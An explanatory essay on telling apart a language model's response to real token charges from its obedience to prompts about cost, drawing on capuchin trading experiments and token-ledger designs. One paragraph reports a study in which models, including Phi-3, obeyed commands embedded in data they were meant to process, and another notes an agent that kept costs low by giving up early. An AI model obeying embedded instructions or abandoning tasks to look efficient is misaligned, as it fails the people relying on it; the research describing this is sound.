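# Testing whether language models respond to costs or only to prompts about costs

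## What is the difference between responding to a cost and obeying a prompt about cost?

A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and the companies that sell access to models charge by the token. Developers therefore tend to limit how many tokens a model may use on a long task. With a budget, prices and things to spend on, the model starts to resemble a subject in an economics experiment. Economists have standard tests for how a subject responds to prices, budgets and losses, and researchers can adapt them to models. Economists first ran some of these tests on animals, but a model, unlike an animal, follows written instructions. When it spends little, it may be responding to what spending costs, or it may just be following its prompt (the text an operator gives it to work from).

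Suppose an operator gives an agent 10,000 tokens to answer ten questions and adds the sentence "Tokens are expensive" to the prompt. The agent's answers average 1,000 tokens, down from about 1,300 on earlier sets of questions with no limit. The drop alone does not show that the agent is economising. Interpreting it requires knowing more about how models use tokens.

### Tokens, budgets and caps

OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters of English or three-quarters of a word, so 10,000 tokens come to roughly 7,500 words. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI bills that reasoning as output even though it is hidden from the user. A shorter visible answer therefore doesn't prove that the response cost less.

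An agent is a model that software has connected to tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. To make a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Agents repeat this loop many times, and every pass uses tokens. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links the spread of agents to a jump in weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models, from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

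A token budget is the total number of tokens a model may use on a task or series of tasks. In an example from *Task budgets*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check a software project for security problems. It writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a tool call, which leaves 95,000. The tool's result also counts, so its 2,800 tokens and the agent's next 4,000 reduce the balance to 88,200. A second result of 1,200 tokens and a final report of 6,000 leave 81,000. Throughout, the software inserts the current balance into the text the model reads.

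Nothing in that software stops the model when the balance reaches zero. Anthropic calls the task budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A cap is a limit that software enforces by stopping the model, whether or not the model was told about it. Anthropic's service has a separate setting that does this, cutting off the response wherever it is. OpenAI's advice on shortening responses likewise lists a maximum number of output tokens separately from written requests such as "Write a 50-word summary."

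### Four explanations of the shorter answers

The simplest explanation is that the agent followed an instruction. Most people who hear "It's cold in here" will shut the window, even though the remark isn't phrased as an order. A model trained on human writing can likewise take "Tokens are expensive" as an instruction to use fewer tokens.

The agent may instead have treated the sentence about cost as information and dropped whatever seemed worth less than it cost.

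Alternatively, the agent may have been responding to a falling balance. In that case, the software reported that 8,700 tokens remained after a first answer of 1,300, and the agent held back on the second question because any tokens it used there would be unavailable for the tenth.

A cap of 10,000 tokens over ten questions could produce the same average even if the agent showed no restraint. The agent could write seven answers of 1,300 tokens each, get cut off 900 tokens into the eighth, and never write the last two.

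All four explanations are possible because the sentence and the limit arrived together, which is common. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* that systems that enforce a limit may also announce it, which mixes any effect of the announcement with the effect of the limit. The explanations can be told apart once the operator changes either the sentence or the deductions and leaves the other alone. For example, the operator could rewrite the sentence but deduct tokens as before, or keep the sentence and, without telling the agent, deduct two tokens from the budget for each one it writes.

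| Explanation | New wording, same charge | Same wording, double charge |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction followed | Length follows the request; "be thorough" makes the answers longer | Answers stay at 1,000 tokens, and the budget runs out after the fifth |
| Described price weighed | Length follows the stated price, however the operator phrases it | Answers stay at 1,000 tokens, because the description is the same |
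| Falling balance | Little change | The first answer stays the same; later ones shrink |
| Cap | The text stops at the same point | The text stops sooner, during the fourth answer |

Doubling the charge without telling the agent leaves the instruction and the described price unchanged, so neither can explain a change in how the agent paces itself. The first answer is a useful check, since the doubled charge cannot shorten an answer written before the software has deducted anything. If that answer again runs to 1,300 tokens, the balance afterwards will be 7,400 instead of the 8,700 that the agent had reason to expect. The agent would then have to cut its answers to about 410 tokens each to finish the other nine questions.

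Real behaviour can mix these causes, but some of them have recognisable effects. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) put 330 questions to three small open models. Instructing the models to give a complete answer within about 200 words, with no cost attached to a longer one, removed 45.3% of the tokens and left only 0.6% of the answers unfinished. Forcing the models to stop early, without checking whether a sentence had ended, removed 32.6% of the tokens and left 59.3% of the answers cut off. A forced stop produces only the opening of the long answer, whereas a model under instruction writes a different, shorter one.

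How much a model shortens its output when prompted is weak evidence of whether it responds to costs. In the same experiment, the instruction shortened one model's output by 17.5% and another's by 68.4%. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same request for brevity shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by 15%, with no truncation in either case. Ranking models by how much they shorten their output under such a prompt would mostly measure how well they follow instructions.

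Caps are harder to spot in agents than in single answers. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) used a ledger that blocks any call to the model that could exceed the remaining budget. Such a ledger stops the agent between steps, so no sentence breaks off in the middle to show that a cap was reached. Nabi and colleagues make a related complaint that in tables listing cost beside success, a run that failed at low cost looks the same as a run that failed because the cap ended it.

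### Directives, descriptions and consequences

An experimenter can impose a cost on an animal without ever mentioning it. This isn't possible with a language model, because everything reaches it as text, including its own balance. For example, Anthropic's *Context windows* documents a message that the company's software adds after each tool call for two older Claude models, in the form "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining".

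An experimenter also cannot count on a model to distinguish text it should obey from text it should only take into account. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) inserted short commands into passages that models were supposed to process. One passage, which the model was to rate as positive or negative, ended with a request for the name of a group of crows. Phi-3 gave its rating and then added that a group of crows is a "murder". None of the models tested separated instructions from data well. The study used 2024 models and outright commands, so it does not prove that a model will obey a mere remark about prices. But it does make it hard to rule out that a model treats "Tokens are expensive" as an instruction.

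The useful distinction is therefore between kinds of text that the model reads. A directive tells the model how to behave, for example "be brief". A description gives the model a price or a limit, and that figure is the stated cost. A consequence is something the model encounters during the task because of its earlier actions, such as a lower balance, a refused call or a tool it can no longer afford. A model can read a directive or a description before it acts.

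The prompts that Nabi and colleagues wrote fall fairly clearly into descriptions, directives and consequences. The sentence that gives the total budget and explains that both input and output count toward it is a description. "Plan your work and stay within this budget" is a directive. A line that reports the remaining budget on every turn shows the agent a consequence of its actions, since the figure depends on how much the agent has used. The warning that the attempt ends at once if the agent exceeds the budget is still a description, even though it describes a consequence.

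Other prompts combine several possible causes of low spending. One in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes an explanation that every generated token counts, a promise of an updated balance after each step, and an order to finish "while staying strictly within your allocated token budget". Any of the three could lead the agent to spend less. A prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) makes the effect of price easier to isolate. Each tool call has a price in dollars, the total budget is $10,000 for 500 questions, and the researchers vary the price from zero to the entire budget. This prompt also includes a rule to use tools only when the model needs outside information, but the rule is the same at every price, so it cannot by itself explain a difference in behavior between prices.

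Some evidence suggests that these distinctions affect behaviour. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) offered 20 models choices between gambles in two forms, both presented as text. One form gave the odds outright, for example a 70% chance of $100. The other listed what each gamble had paid over 20 or 100 past rounds. Conversational models chose very differently in the two forms, while models trained for mathematical reasoning shifted only modestly. But the past rounds were simulated and did not result from the models' own choices, so the experiment compares two ways of informing a model and does not test how models respond to consequences.

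*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) comes closer to testing this difference, with questions to the user as the scarce resource instead of tokens. The researchers scored customer-service agents on how much of the user's attention their questions took up. A prompt to ask sparingly lowered the average score from 29.5 to 24.9, while a limit of one to three questions lowered it to 13.7. But the researchers both stated the limit in the prompt and enforced it by refusing further questions, so the averages cannot show whether the agents chose their questions with the limit in mind or were just stopped when they reached it.

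A sceptic could object that a balance is just more text, and that a model may have learned to finish when the number is low much as it has learned to shorten its answers when asked. Anthropic's documentation gives this objection some support. If a developer's program subtracts past spending from the balance while also resending the whole conversation, the displayed balance falls too fast. Claude responds to the displayed balance rather than the true one, so it finishes earlier than it needs to.

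A charge has to reach the model through text, but a balance shown in that text is still a consequence if the charge itself changes it, without anyone editing the prompt. A display that no longer tracks the account is only a stated cost, even if it looks like a meter.

### Cost-sensitivity

The charged cost is what the software deducts from the budget when the model acts. Cost-sensitivity is a change in behaviour caused by a change in charged cost while the wording of the prompt stays fixed. Testing one prompt can show cost-sensitivity under that prompt, but a claim about the model in general needs the same response under several wordings, including a neutral one, so the experiment must vary wording and charge independently. If the agent in the example shortens its later answers after the charge doubles, whether or not its prompt calls tokens expensive, it is cost-sensitive. If it shortens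 them only when the prompt calls tokens expensive, its response to the charge depends on that wording.

Budget compliance means staying within a limit for any reason. It is a weaker achievement than responding to a cost, because an agent can comply without using the budget to decide anything. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose costs were low largely because it gave up early.

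The definition doesn't require feelings. A route planner that avoids toll roads when tolls rise is cost-sensitive, though nobody thinks it minds paying. The money can also be someone else's. A model that saves tokens because its training rewarded saving the user's money still counts, as long as its spending changes with the charge. Similarly, an employee who books a cheaper train on the company's account is responding to the fare.

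A model can obey a prompt about cost and respond to the cost at the same time. If it is told to "spend the user's money wisely", for example, it might cut back when the charge rises and spend freely when it falls. It is then responding to the cost under that prompt, but only changing the prompt can show whether it would also do so under others.

The difference matters in practice because operators change prompts all the time. If an agent used few tokens in testing only because its prompt said "Tokens are expensive", it will go back to long answers in a deployment whose prompt asks for thoroughness, even though the price per token is the same. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, found that an instruction to develop several approaches and implement the best one multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4 across six models, with about the same success. Repeating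 the task description word for word made almost no difference, so the effect came from what the added words asked for rather than from their number. The effects also depended on the software around the model. Prompts that gave only the goal reduced reasoning in one program but made the work harder to verify in another.

Even prompts that never mention effort or expense change how much an agent spends. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) cut full task specifications down to a user story, a short account of what a user needs, and spending rose by 29.7%, with increases ranging from 13% to 115% across tasks. Part of that increase is reasonable, since the agent has to work out what the prompt leaves out.

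An instruction to economise also does not distinguish waste from useful work. Weinberger and Hozez tested an efficiency prompt that included a rule for when to stop. It did no harm on well-specified tasks. On an ambiguous task, three of five runs with the prompt failed the hidden tests because the agents had not opened the file that contained the requirements. None of the five runs without the prompt failed. Five runs is a tiny sample, but the mechanism is clear enough, since reading the file would have used only a few tokens and prevented the failures.

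## How have economists tested cost-sensitivity in animals that cannot be instructed?

Experimenters cannot tell a monkey that apples have become cheaper. The monkey has to learn this by trading, so if it then buys more apples, it cannot be responding to a statement about price. *Are the roots of human economic systems shared with non-human primates?* (Addessi, Beran and colleagues, 2020) contrasts experiments that present odds and prices in symbols with experiments in which the subject learns them over repeated trials. Symbols could in principle work with some animals, but researchers mostly rely on repeated trials.

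Economists began with rats and pigeons. In the 1970s John Kagel and colleagues trained them to use levers that each delivered a different reward, then allowed them a limited number of presses. The presses served as a budget, and the reward per press set the price. When the researchers changed the prices, the animals mostly chose like consumers trying to get the most from a budget, as Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos recount in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006). The experiments in that paper gave capuchins, small South American monkeys, something closer to money.

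### Teaching monkeys to trade

Chen and colleagues taught six adult capuchins that had never traded before to swap exchange tokens, inch-wide aluminium discs, for food. In each session, a monkey entered a testing chamber and found a budget of usually 12 exchange tokens on a tray. Two experimenters wearing different colours stood on opposite sides, each holding a dish of food in one hand and extending the other, empty. The monkey put an exchange token in one experimenter's empty hand and received that person's food. The experimenters then swapped sides, so a monkey that preferred one of them had to follow that person back and forth.

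The session ended when the monkey had spent all its tokens. A monkey got nothing for throwing a token out of the chamber or handing over several at once. The monkeys had ample food and water outside the sessions, so they were trading for treats rather than to relieve hunger.

Three of the monkeys took part in the price experiment. The researchers chose gelatin cubes for two monkeys and grapes for the third, because each monkey would reliably buy that food alongside apple. Every piece cost one exchange token at first. Once a monkey's purchases varied by no more than one token over five sessions, the researchers recorded its choices for about another week.

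The apple trader then began giving two pieces for each token, which halved the price of apple. The researchers also cut the budget to nine or ten tokens.

| Monkey | Budget before and after | Share spent on apple | Pieces of apple per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| FL | 12, then 10 | 47%, then 69% | 5.6, then 13.8 |
| NN | 12, then 10 | 42%, then 64% | 5.0, then 12.8 |
| AG | 12, then 9 | 51%, then 50% | 6.1, then 9.0 |

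All three monkeys got more apple once each exchange token bought twice as much of it. FL and NN also moved much of their spending to apple. AG spent half of its tokens on apple at either price, so it got more only because apple was cheaper.

### Why the budget fell with the price

A price cut makes apple cheaper relative to other food, but it also makes the monkey richer, because its old purchases now cost less. A compensated price change removes that extra wealth by pairing the new price with a budget just large enough to buy what the monkey bought before.

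Suppose a subject has 12 exchange tokens and buys six units each of foods A and B, which cost one token per unit. The price of A then falls to 0.5 tokens. The same purchases would now cost 6 × 0.5 + 6 × 1 = 9 tokens, so the experimenter cuts the budget to 9.

If the subject responds by buying four of A and seven of B, it spends 4 × 0.5 + 7 × 1 = 9 exchange tokens. At the old prices this bundle cost 4 + 7 = 11, so the subject could have bought it with one token to spare, but it chose six of each instead. The new choice contradicts the old one, because the subject can still afford six of each but now picks the bundle it rejected before.

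The same is true whenever the subject buys fewer than six units of A. If it buys *a* units and spends the rest of its 9 on B, the bundle would have cost 9 + *a*/2 at the old prices, which is less than 12 when *a* is less than six. If it buys more than six units, the new bundle would have cost more than 12, so the subject could not have chosen it earlier and there is no contradiction.

Economists call this reasoning revealed preference because it infers preferences from purchases alone. Its basic rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a subject that buys bundle *x* when it could have afforded a different bundle *y* must not buy *y* at other prices while it can still afford *x*. In symbols, where *p·x* is the cost of bundle *x* at prices *p*, if the subject buys *x* at prices *p* and *p·y* ≤ *p·x*, then *q·x* > *q·y* must hold at any other prices *q* at which it buys *y*.

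The generalised axiom extends this to chains of choices and allows for ties. If a subject bought *x* when it could afford *y*, and bought *y* when it could afford *z*, then *x* counts as at least as good as *z*, even if the subject never chose between them directly. The subject violates the axiom if it also buys *z* when *x* would have cost less. The purchase of four and seven in the example breaks both axioms. Chen and colleagues cite the economist Hal Varian's 1982 proof that choices satisfy the generalised axiom exactly when they could have come from maximising a utility function (a consistent score for every bundle) with a few standard properties.

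With real monkeys, the compensation was only approximate. FL's old purchases, 5.6 pieces of apple and 6.4 of gelatin, would have cost 9.2 exchange tokens at the new prices, and FL had 10. The extra 0.8 tokens could have bought at most 1.6 more pieces of apple, but FL bought 8.2 more.

### Passing the test by accident

The three monkeys satisfied the generalised axiom easily, but so would a subject that ignored prices. In the worked example, a subject that tossed a coin for each of its nine exchange tokens after the price change would fail only if it bought fewer than six of A, which means spending at most two exchange tokens on A. The probability of that is 46/512, or about 9%, in a single session, and it is close to zero if the researcher averages many sessions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which the economist Gary Becker had pointed out in 1962.

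They therefore also tested whether each monkey changed the share of its trades that went to apple. FL and NN each did, by 22 percentage points, and shifts that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. AG's spending is ambiguous because a monkey would spend this way if it consistently preferred to split its budget equally between the two foods, or if it picked traders without looking at what they offered. AG later became unresponsive, and the researchers dropped it from the study.

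Two clear responses out of three is thin evidence, but a larger experiment supports it. In *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects*, Catapano, Buttrick and colleagues (2014) wanted to study what monkeys infer from prices, so they first checked that the animals noticed them. Eight capuchins from the same colony, including one labelled AG, divided 12 exchange tokens between two colours of gelatin. The researchers then raised the amount of each monkey's less favoured colour from one piece per token to three. All eight monkeys spent more on that colour than before, and it made up 81% of their purchases on average. The budget stayed at 12 tokens, so this was not a compensated price change and it does little to test the axioms. But a monkey that ignored prices would have had no reason to change its spending.

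The two experiments show that capuchins divide their spending differently when prices change, and that they can learn to do so without instructions. Neither experiment tested whether the monkeys would save tokens for later. They could not keep exchange tokens for another day, and sessions in the original experiment ended only when the budget was gone. The monkeys also traded one exchange token at a time, so they could respond to the price of apple without tracking how many tokens were left, and a smaller budget simply meant a shorter session. An agent that rations its text tokens over ten questions must also use fewer on the early questions to leave enough for the later ones.

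### Elasticity and the highest price an animal will pay

The axioms can only sort choices into consistent and inconsistent ones. To measure how strongly a subject responds to a price, economists use price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity chosen for a one per cent change in price. For large changes, a convenient method is to divide the logarithm of the quantity ratio by the logarithm of the price ratio, which gives the same answer whether the price goes up or comes back down. If a price doubles and purchases fall from 10 to 6, the elasticity is ln(0.6)/ln(2), or about −0.74.

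An elasticity between 0 and −1 means the subject buys less when the price rises but spends more in total. Here, its spending rises from 10 × 1 = 10 to 6 × 2 = 12. At −1, purchases would fall to 5 and spending would stay at 10. Below −1, the subject cuts back so much that its total spending falls.

Applied to the capuchins' purchases of apple, the same formula gives about −1.3 for FL, −1.4 for NN and −0.6 for AG, with the reduced budgets included. AG may not have responded to anything, even though −0.6 looks like a moderate response to price. A subject can produce a negative elasticity without changing its behavior. If it always puts half of a fixed budget of 12 into apple, it gets six pieces at a price of 1 and three at a price of 2, which is an elasticity of −1. When a subject spends all of a fixed budget, a fall in the quantity bought is partly arithmetic, so a change in how the subject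 divides its spending is better evidence of cost-sensitivity.

An experimenter can repeat the test at many prices and plot the quantity bought at each as a demand curve. Animal welfare scientists use these curves to find out what captive animals value. The price is usually work, such as pressing a lever or pushing open a weighted door to reach food, company or a place to nest, and the researcher raises it by requiring more presses or adding weight. Suppose a hen eats ten portions of food a day when each requires one peck at a key and nine when each requires 20, while its visits to a dust bath fall from ten to two over the same range. The hen's demand for food is much less elastic than its demand for dust-bathing, which a welfare scientist would take as a sign that food matters more to it.

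The other common measure is the most effort the animal will make to reach something before it gives up. This measure can rank resources differently from the demand curve. A hen may want a nest only once a day, however easy it is to reach, but push a very heavy door to get to it. A count of visits would then understate how much the nest matters to her.

Both measures depend on what else the animal has. *Nonhuman gamblers* (Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes closed economies, in which an animal has to earn all of its food during the experiment, from open ones, in which it gets more food afterwards. An animal that expects a free meal in an hour has less reason to work hard for food now. The capuchins, which had ample food, were in an open economy. The measures also depend on the animal's strength. A hen that stops at the heaviest door may not want the nest enough, or may be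 unable to move the door, in which case her stopping point is not evidence about her preferences. Some experimenters use pain instead of work, which raises ethical problems but is harder for the animal to ignore.

### Two traders and the same amount of apple

Chen and colleagues then tested whether capuchins treat losses differently from gains. They kept FL and NN, added three monkeys, and had the traders offer only apple. The traders now sometimes added a piece or took one away after the monkey had paid. Before each new test, the monkeys practiced for several days with one trader available at a time, so that they met both offers equally often.

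| Test | One trader | Other trader | Share of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better average | Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 13% and 87% |
| Bonus or loss | Shows 1, gives 1 or 2 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 71% and 29% |
| Sure loss | Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 | 79% and 21% |

The better-average test checked whether the monkeys could learn what a gamble was worth. They could, and they strongly favoured the trader who delivered 1.5 pieces on average over the one who always delivered one.

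In the bonus-or-loss test, each trader delivered one piece of food half of the time and two pieces the other half. The traders differed only in what they showed the monkey first. One showed a single piece and sometimes added a bonus, while the other showed two and sometimes took one back. All five monkeys preferred the trader who sometimes added a piece. They had just finished a test in which the trader who showed two pieces was the better choice, so habit would have favored that trader. Monkeys and apes also usually find it hard to reach for a small amount of food to get a larger one, yet these capuchins readily chose the trader who showed less.

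The monkeys were evidently comparing what they got with what they had been led to expect, which economists call reference dependence. Loss aversion is the stronger claim that a loss has more weight than a gain of the same size. To support it, the researchers compared the bonus-or-loss test with the sure-loss test, in which both traders always delivered one piece but one of them always showed two. Let L be the weight of losing a piece and G the weight of gaining one. In the bonus-or-loss test, a 50% chance of a gain attracts the monkey to one trader and a 50% chance of a loss repels it from the other, for a combined effect of ½L + ½G. In the sure-loss test, the effect is L. The monkeys showed a stronger preference in the sure-loss test, 79% against 71%, so L would have to be greater than ½L + ½G, and therefore greater than G.

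A difference of eight percentage points is weak support for that conclusion. It was statistically significant for the five monkeys together, but not for any one of them. Every monkey also took the sure-loss test last, after many sessions of learning to avoid a trader who showed two pieces, and the extra practice may have strengthened the preference.

### Was it the loss or the wait?

In *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys*, Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) proposed a simpler explanation, that the monkeys preferred food that arrived sooner. A trader who removes a piece before handing over the dish keeps the monkey waiting. Their three experiments, with monkeys and with people, gave results that fit this explanation. They did not dispute the price experiment, which they grouped with earlier evidence that primates respond to prices and income.

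Delay explains the sure-loss test well, because the trader who showed two pieces always had to remove one and the other trader never had to do anything. It explains the bonus-or-loss test less well, because both traders altered the dish on half of the trades. Suppose a wait reduces the value of a piece of apple from 1 to 0.9. The trader who adds pieces then delivers either one piece at once or two after a wait, worth (1 + 1.8)/2 = 1.4 on average. The trader who removes pieces delivers either two at once or one after a wait, worth (2 + 0.9)/2 = 1.45. An impatient monkey should slightly prefer the trader who removes pieces, but the capuchins preferred the one who adds them. Delay could produce their choices only if removing a piece took much longer than adding one. If adding reduces the value by 10%, removing has to reduce it by more than 20%.

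The objection still seriously weakens the claim of loss aversion, which rests on the preference being stronger in the sure-loss test, where delay would have inflated it. The evidence for reference dependence holds up better. Capuchins clearly dislike waiting. When Catapano and colleagues offered six of them cereal immediately or the same cereal after 30 seconds, each monkey bought the delayed cereal less than half the time, and the preference was statistically clear for four of them. That delay was much longer than the time it takes to remove a piece of apple.

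In its next study of the capuchins, the Yale group controlled for time while testing a related bias, but it did not rerun the trader test with equal waits. The bias was the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more to give something up than one would pay to get it. Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos (2008), in *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, first found a fruit and a cereal that each of five capuchins bought about equally often. They then gave the monkeys one of these foods instead of exchange tokens, and let them eat it or trade it for the other. If owning the food made no difference, the monkeys should have traded about half. They traded 1.7% of the fruit and 15% of the cereal.

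The monkeys gave up 93% of the fruit and 82% of the cereal for a marshmallow-filled treat, so they understood that they could trade food. To compensate for the effort of trading, Lakshminaryanan and colleagues added an oat to the offer, after finding that one oat was enough to make every monkey trade an exchange token. The monkeys still traded only 5% of the fruit and 22% of the cereal. This control is weaker than it looks because a token is useless except for trading, whereas a monkey that trades fruit gives up something it could eat.

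To control for the time trading takes, the researchers gave the monkeys almonds in their shells and offered almonds that were already shelled in return, so that trading was the quicker way to eat. Four monkeys together traded two of their 48 almonds, and the fifth traded all 12 of its almonds. Impatience cannot explain why the four kept the slower food, though capuchins crack nuts in the wild and may not much mind shelling them. The result makes it more plausible that capuchins are reluctant to give things up, but it does not show that this reluctance drove their choice of trader.

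An experiment with starlings tested responses to losses without taking any food away. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) describes how Marsh and Kacelnik taught the birds to expect either one or seven pellets of food, then let them choose between a certain four pellets and a gamble on two or six. Both options were gains for a bird that expected one pellet and losses for a bird that expected seven. The effect was comparable to the one in people, who tend to take more risks when facing losses. This is evidence that animals judge rewards against an expectation, but it does not measure whether losses weigh more than gains.

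Results from people are another reason for caution. Paglieri and colleagues describe a later capuchin experiment in which the monkeys preferred a risky trader when both traders took pieces away and, less strongly, a safe trader when both added them. When Silberberg and others tested adult humans with the same procedure, they did not find this pattern, although people reliably show it when they choose between gambles described in words. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the repeated trading may have bored or embarrassed the participants. The trading and verbal procedures may also measure different things, in which case similar results in monkeys and people need not have the same cause.

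### Does a high price look like a sign of quality?

For people, a price is information as well as an obstacle. Catapano and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated the same wine as more pleasant when it was labelled $45 or $90 than when it was labelled $5 or $10. This could have been a demand effect, in which subjects change their behaviour because they infer what the experimenter wants, or the participants may have wanted to seem to have expensive taste. But brain activity linked to reward also rose with the stated price, and in another experiment people who had paid more for an energy drink got a bigger boost from it on a set of puzzles.

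A test of cost-sensitivity is harder to interpret if a high price makes a good more attractive, because a price rise then pushes demand both up and down. Catapano and colleagues tested whether this happens in capuchins. They taught seven monkeys that a token bought three pieces of one colour of flavoured ice but only one piece of another. Then they took the tokens away and offered one piece of each colour for free. The experimenter making the offer did not know which colour had been expensive, and so could not give the monkeys hints. Learning the prices did not detectably change the monkeys' choices.

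The same thing happened with gelatin. Eight monkeys bought the cheaper colour 81% of the time when they were paying. When they could choose for free between other pairs of colours whose prices they had learned, they took the expensive colour 53% of the time, which is no different from chance. To rule out differences in flavour, Catapano and colleagues also sold identical cereal under two "brands", marked by symbols on the cups and on the traders' shirts. The four monkeys that completed this test chose the expensive brand between 48% and 53% of the time when it was free.

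In a final experiment with a cereal that was new to them, six monkeys bought the expensive brand in at most 15% of their trades. The brands tasted the same, so any monkey that likes cereal would choose three pieces of the cheap one over one piece of the expensive one. When the choice was free, four of the monkeys showed no clear preference and two favoured the brand that had been cheap. Most of the monkeys had therefore avoided the expensive brand because of its price and not because they had come to like it less, and none had come to like it more.

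With four to eight monkeys each, the experiments could have missed a small effect of price on liking. The monkeys had also eaten three times as much of the cheap food while learning the prices, which Catapano and colleagues concede could have influenced their preferences. Still, the results fit the researchers' preferred explanation, that people link price to quality because they know how markets work. Capuchins lack that knowledge, so an experimenter can raise a price for them and be fairly confident of having changed only a cost. A subject that has learned about markets, whether by shopping or by training on human writing, may also take the higher price as a sign of quality, and an experimenter who looks at its purchases will see only the net effect of the two.

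## How can a token budget be made into a cost that a model can notice?

Aluminium discs had no value to capuchins until the monkeys could trade them for apple, and text tokens start out much the same way for a language model. By default, a model writes until it has finished, and someone else pays for the tokens. To test how a model responds to prices, an experimenter therefore first has to set up a small economy in which tokens can buy something.

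That economy needs a common unit for measuring actions as different as a search and a paragraph of reasoning, and a ledger that deducts the cost of each action from a balance the model can see. The software should do the subtraction, because a model's arithmetic error could be mistaken for indifference to cost. One balance should cover a series of tasks. If it refills before every question, the model cannot use tokens saved on the first question for the second, so it has no reason to save them. Finally, the budget must be too small to cover everything the model would otherwise choose to do.

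### Giving tokens a value

Economists who run laboratory experiments on people have a similar difficulty, because nobody naturally wants units of an abstract commodity. The economist Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out the usual solution, which is to induce a value by promising to redeem the units for cash. Suppose a subject can redeem the first unit for $10, the second for $8, the third for $6 and the fourth for $4. If each unit costs $5, she makes the most money by buying three. The experimenter can work out how many she should buy at any price without knowing her tastes, provided she prefers more money to less.

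Smith called this condition nonsatiation. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980), he defined it as always choosing the larger reward when the choice is costless and the options are otherwise identical. Healy's lecture notes, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), list four more conditions from Smith's work. Saliency means the subject's actions determine the reward and the subject understands how, which rules out a flat fee for showing up. Dominance means the reward outweighs the trouble of earning it. Privacy means subjects see only their own payoffs, and parallelism means the results also hold outside the laboratory.

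Promising a model money seems not to affect its accuracy. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. The models got 68.1% right when the prompt said there was no payment and 68.6% when it offered $0.50 per correct answer. Every prompt had already asked for as much accuracy as possible, so the safer conclusion is that imaginary money added nothing to that request. Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have no effort to adjust, which goes too far because a model that reasons before answering can write more or less.

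A more promising reward is success at the task, since developers train models to complete tasks. Tokens would then be valuable for what they buy, as the capuchins' discs were. Nonsatiation is then a reasonable assumption about correct answers, but not about tokens, which are only a means to them. The experiment can also meet the saliency condition if the model sees how many tokens each action uses and what the remaining balance can buy. A hidden cap fails that condition. Privacy is easy to arrange for one model with one account, but parallelism remains an open question until someone compares the results with behaviour in deployment.

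Dominance is harder to judge. Smith warned in a 1980 chapter that thinking and calculating take effort that the experimenter can't observe. Experimenters therefore often pay participants in market experiments a small commission on each trade to compensate. With a model, the ledger can count written reasoning and charge for it. But training may also have given the model habits, such as writing long answers, that influence it more than the budget does.

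*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* provides some evidence for such habits. Two small Qwen models struggled to finish tasks within budget even though they saw their total and remaining budgets at every turn. Further training on task success alone, with the same budget messages, helped less than training that also penalised going over budget. A fixed negative reward for any excess generally produced the best compliance, while a penalty that grew with the excess most often produced the most successes within budget. Such training is the closest equivalent to giving a model a financial incentive, because the reward changes what the model does later.

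### How a ledger charges and refuses

The ledger that Nolasque and colleagues built for questions about financial reports is a useful model. Its unit is the output-equivalent token. The company that sells GPT-5.4 mini, the model in the experiment, charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so the ledger counts each input token as 0.75/4.50, or about 0.17, of an output token. (The paper's formula for the budget adds the two kinds at equal weight, which doesn't match this description.)

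Before each call to the model, the ledger counts the tokens in the prompt and reserves enough tokens for the longest answer the call allows. If the total exceeds the balance, the ledger blocks the call. Otherwise the call goes ahead, and the ledger then deducts the tokens in the actual answer and releases the rest of the reservation.

Suppose the balance is 1,000 and a call has a prompt of 2,000 tokens and a maximum answer of 256. The prompt counts as 340, so the ledger reserves 596 and allows the call. The answer takes only 100 tokens, so the charge is 440 and the balance falls to 560. The ledger then refuses an identical second call because it would have to reserve 596 again, even though the charge for another 100-token answer would be only 440. The agent ends with more than half of its budget unused. An experimenter who looked only at the total charge would think the agent had chosen to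 use less, so the ledger has to record refused calls as well as charges.

Nolasque and colleagues ran 1,000 questions through two systems at 14 budgets, from 250 to 42,000 output-equivalent tokens. One system made a single call to the model. The other planned its searches, drafted an answer, checked it and sometimes repaired it. Budgets of 250 and 500 tokens were too small for a prompt and an answer, so both systems scored zero. At 1,000 tokens, the single call got 18% of the questions right, while the second system used up its budget on the plan and got only one of the 1,000 right. From 1,500 tokens upwards, the second system did better, reaching about 44% at the largest budget, against 40% for the single call.

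The pattern of token use changed with the budget in this experiment, but the model did not choose it, because the researchers had fixed in advance how many searches, drafts and repairs each budget allowed. A ledger can test cost-sensitivity only if the model makes those choices.

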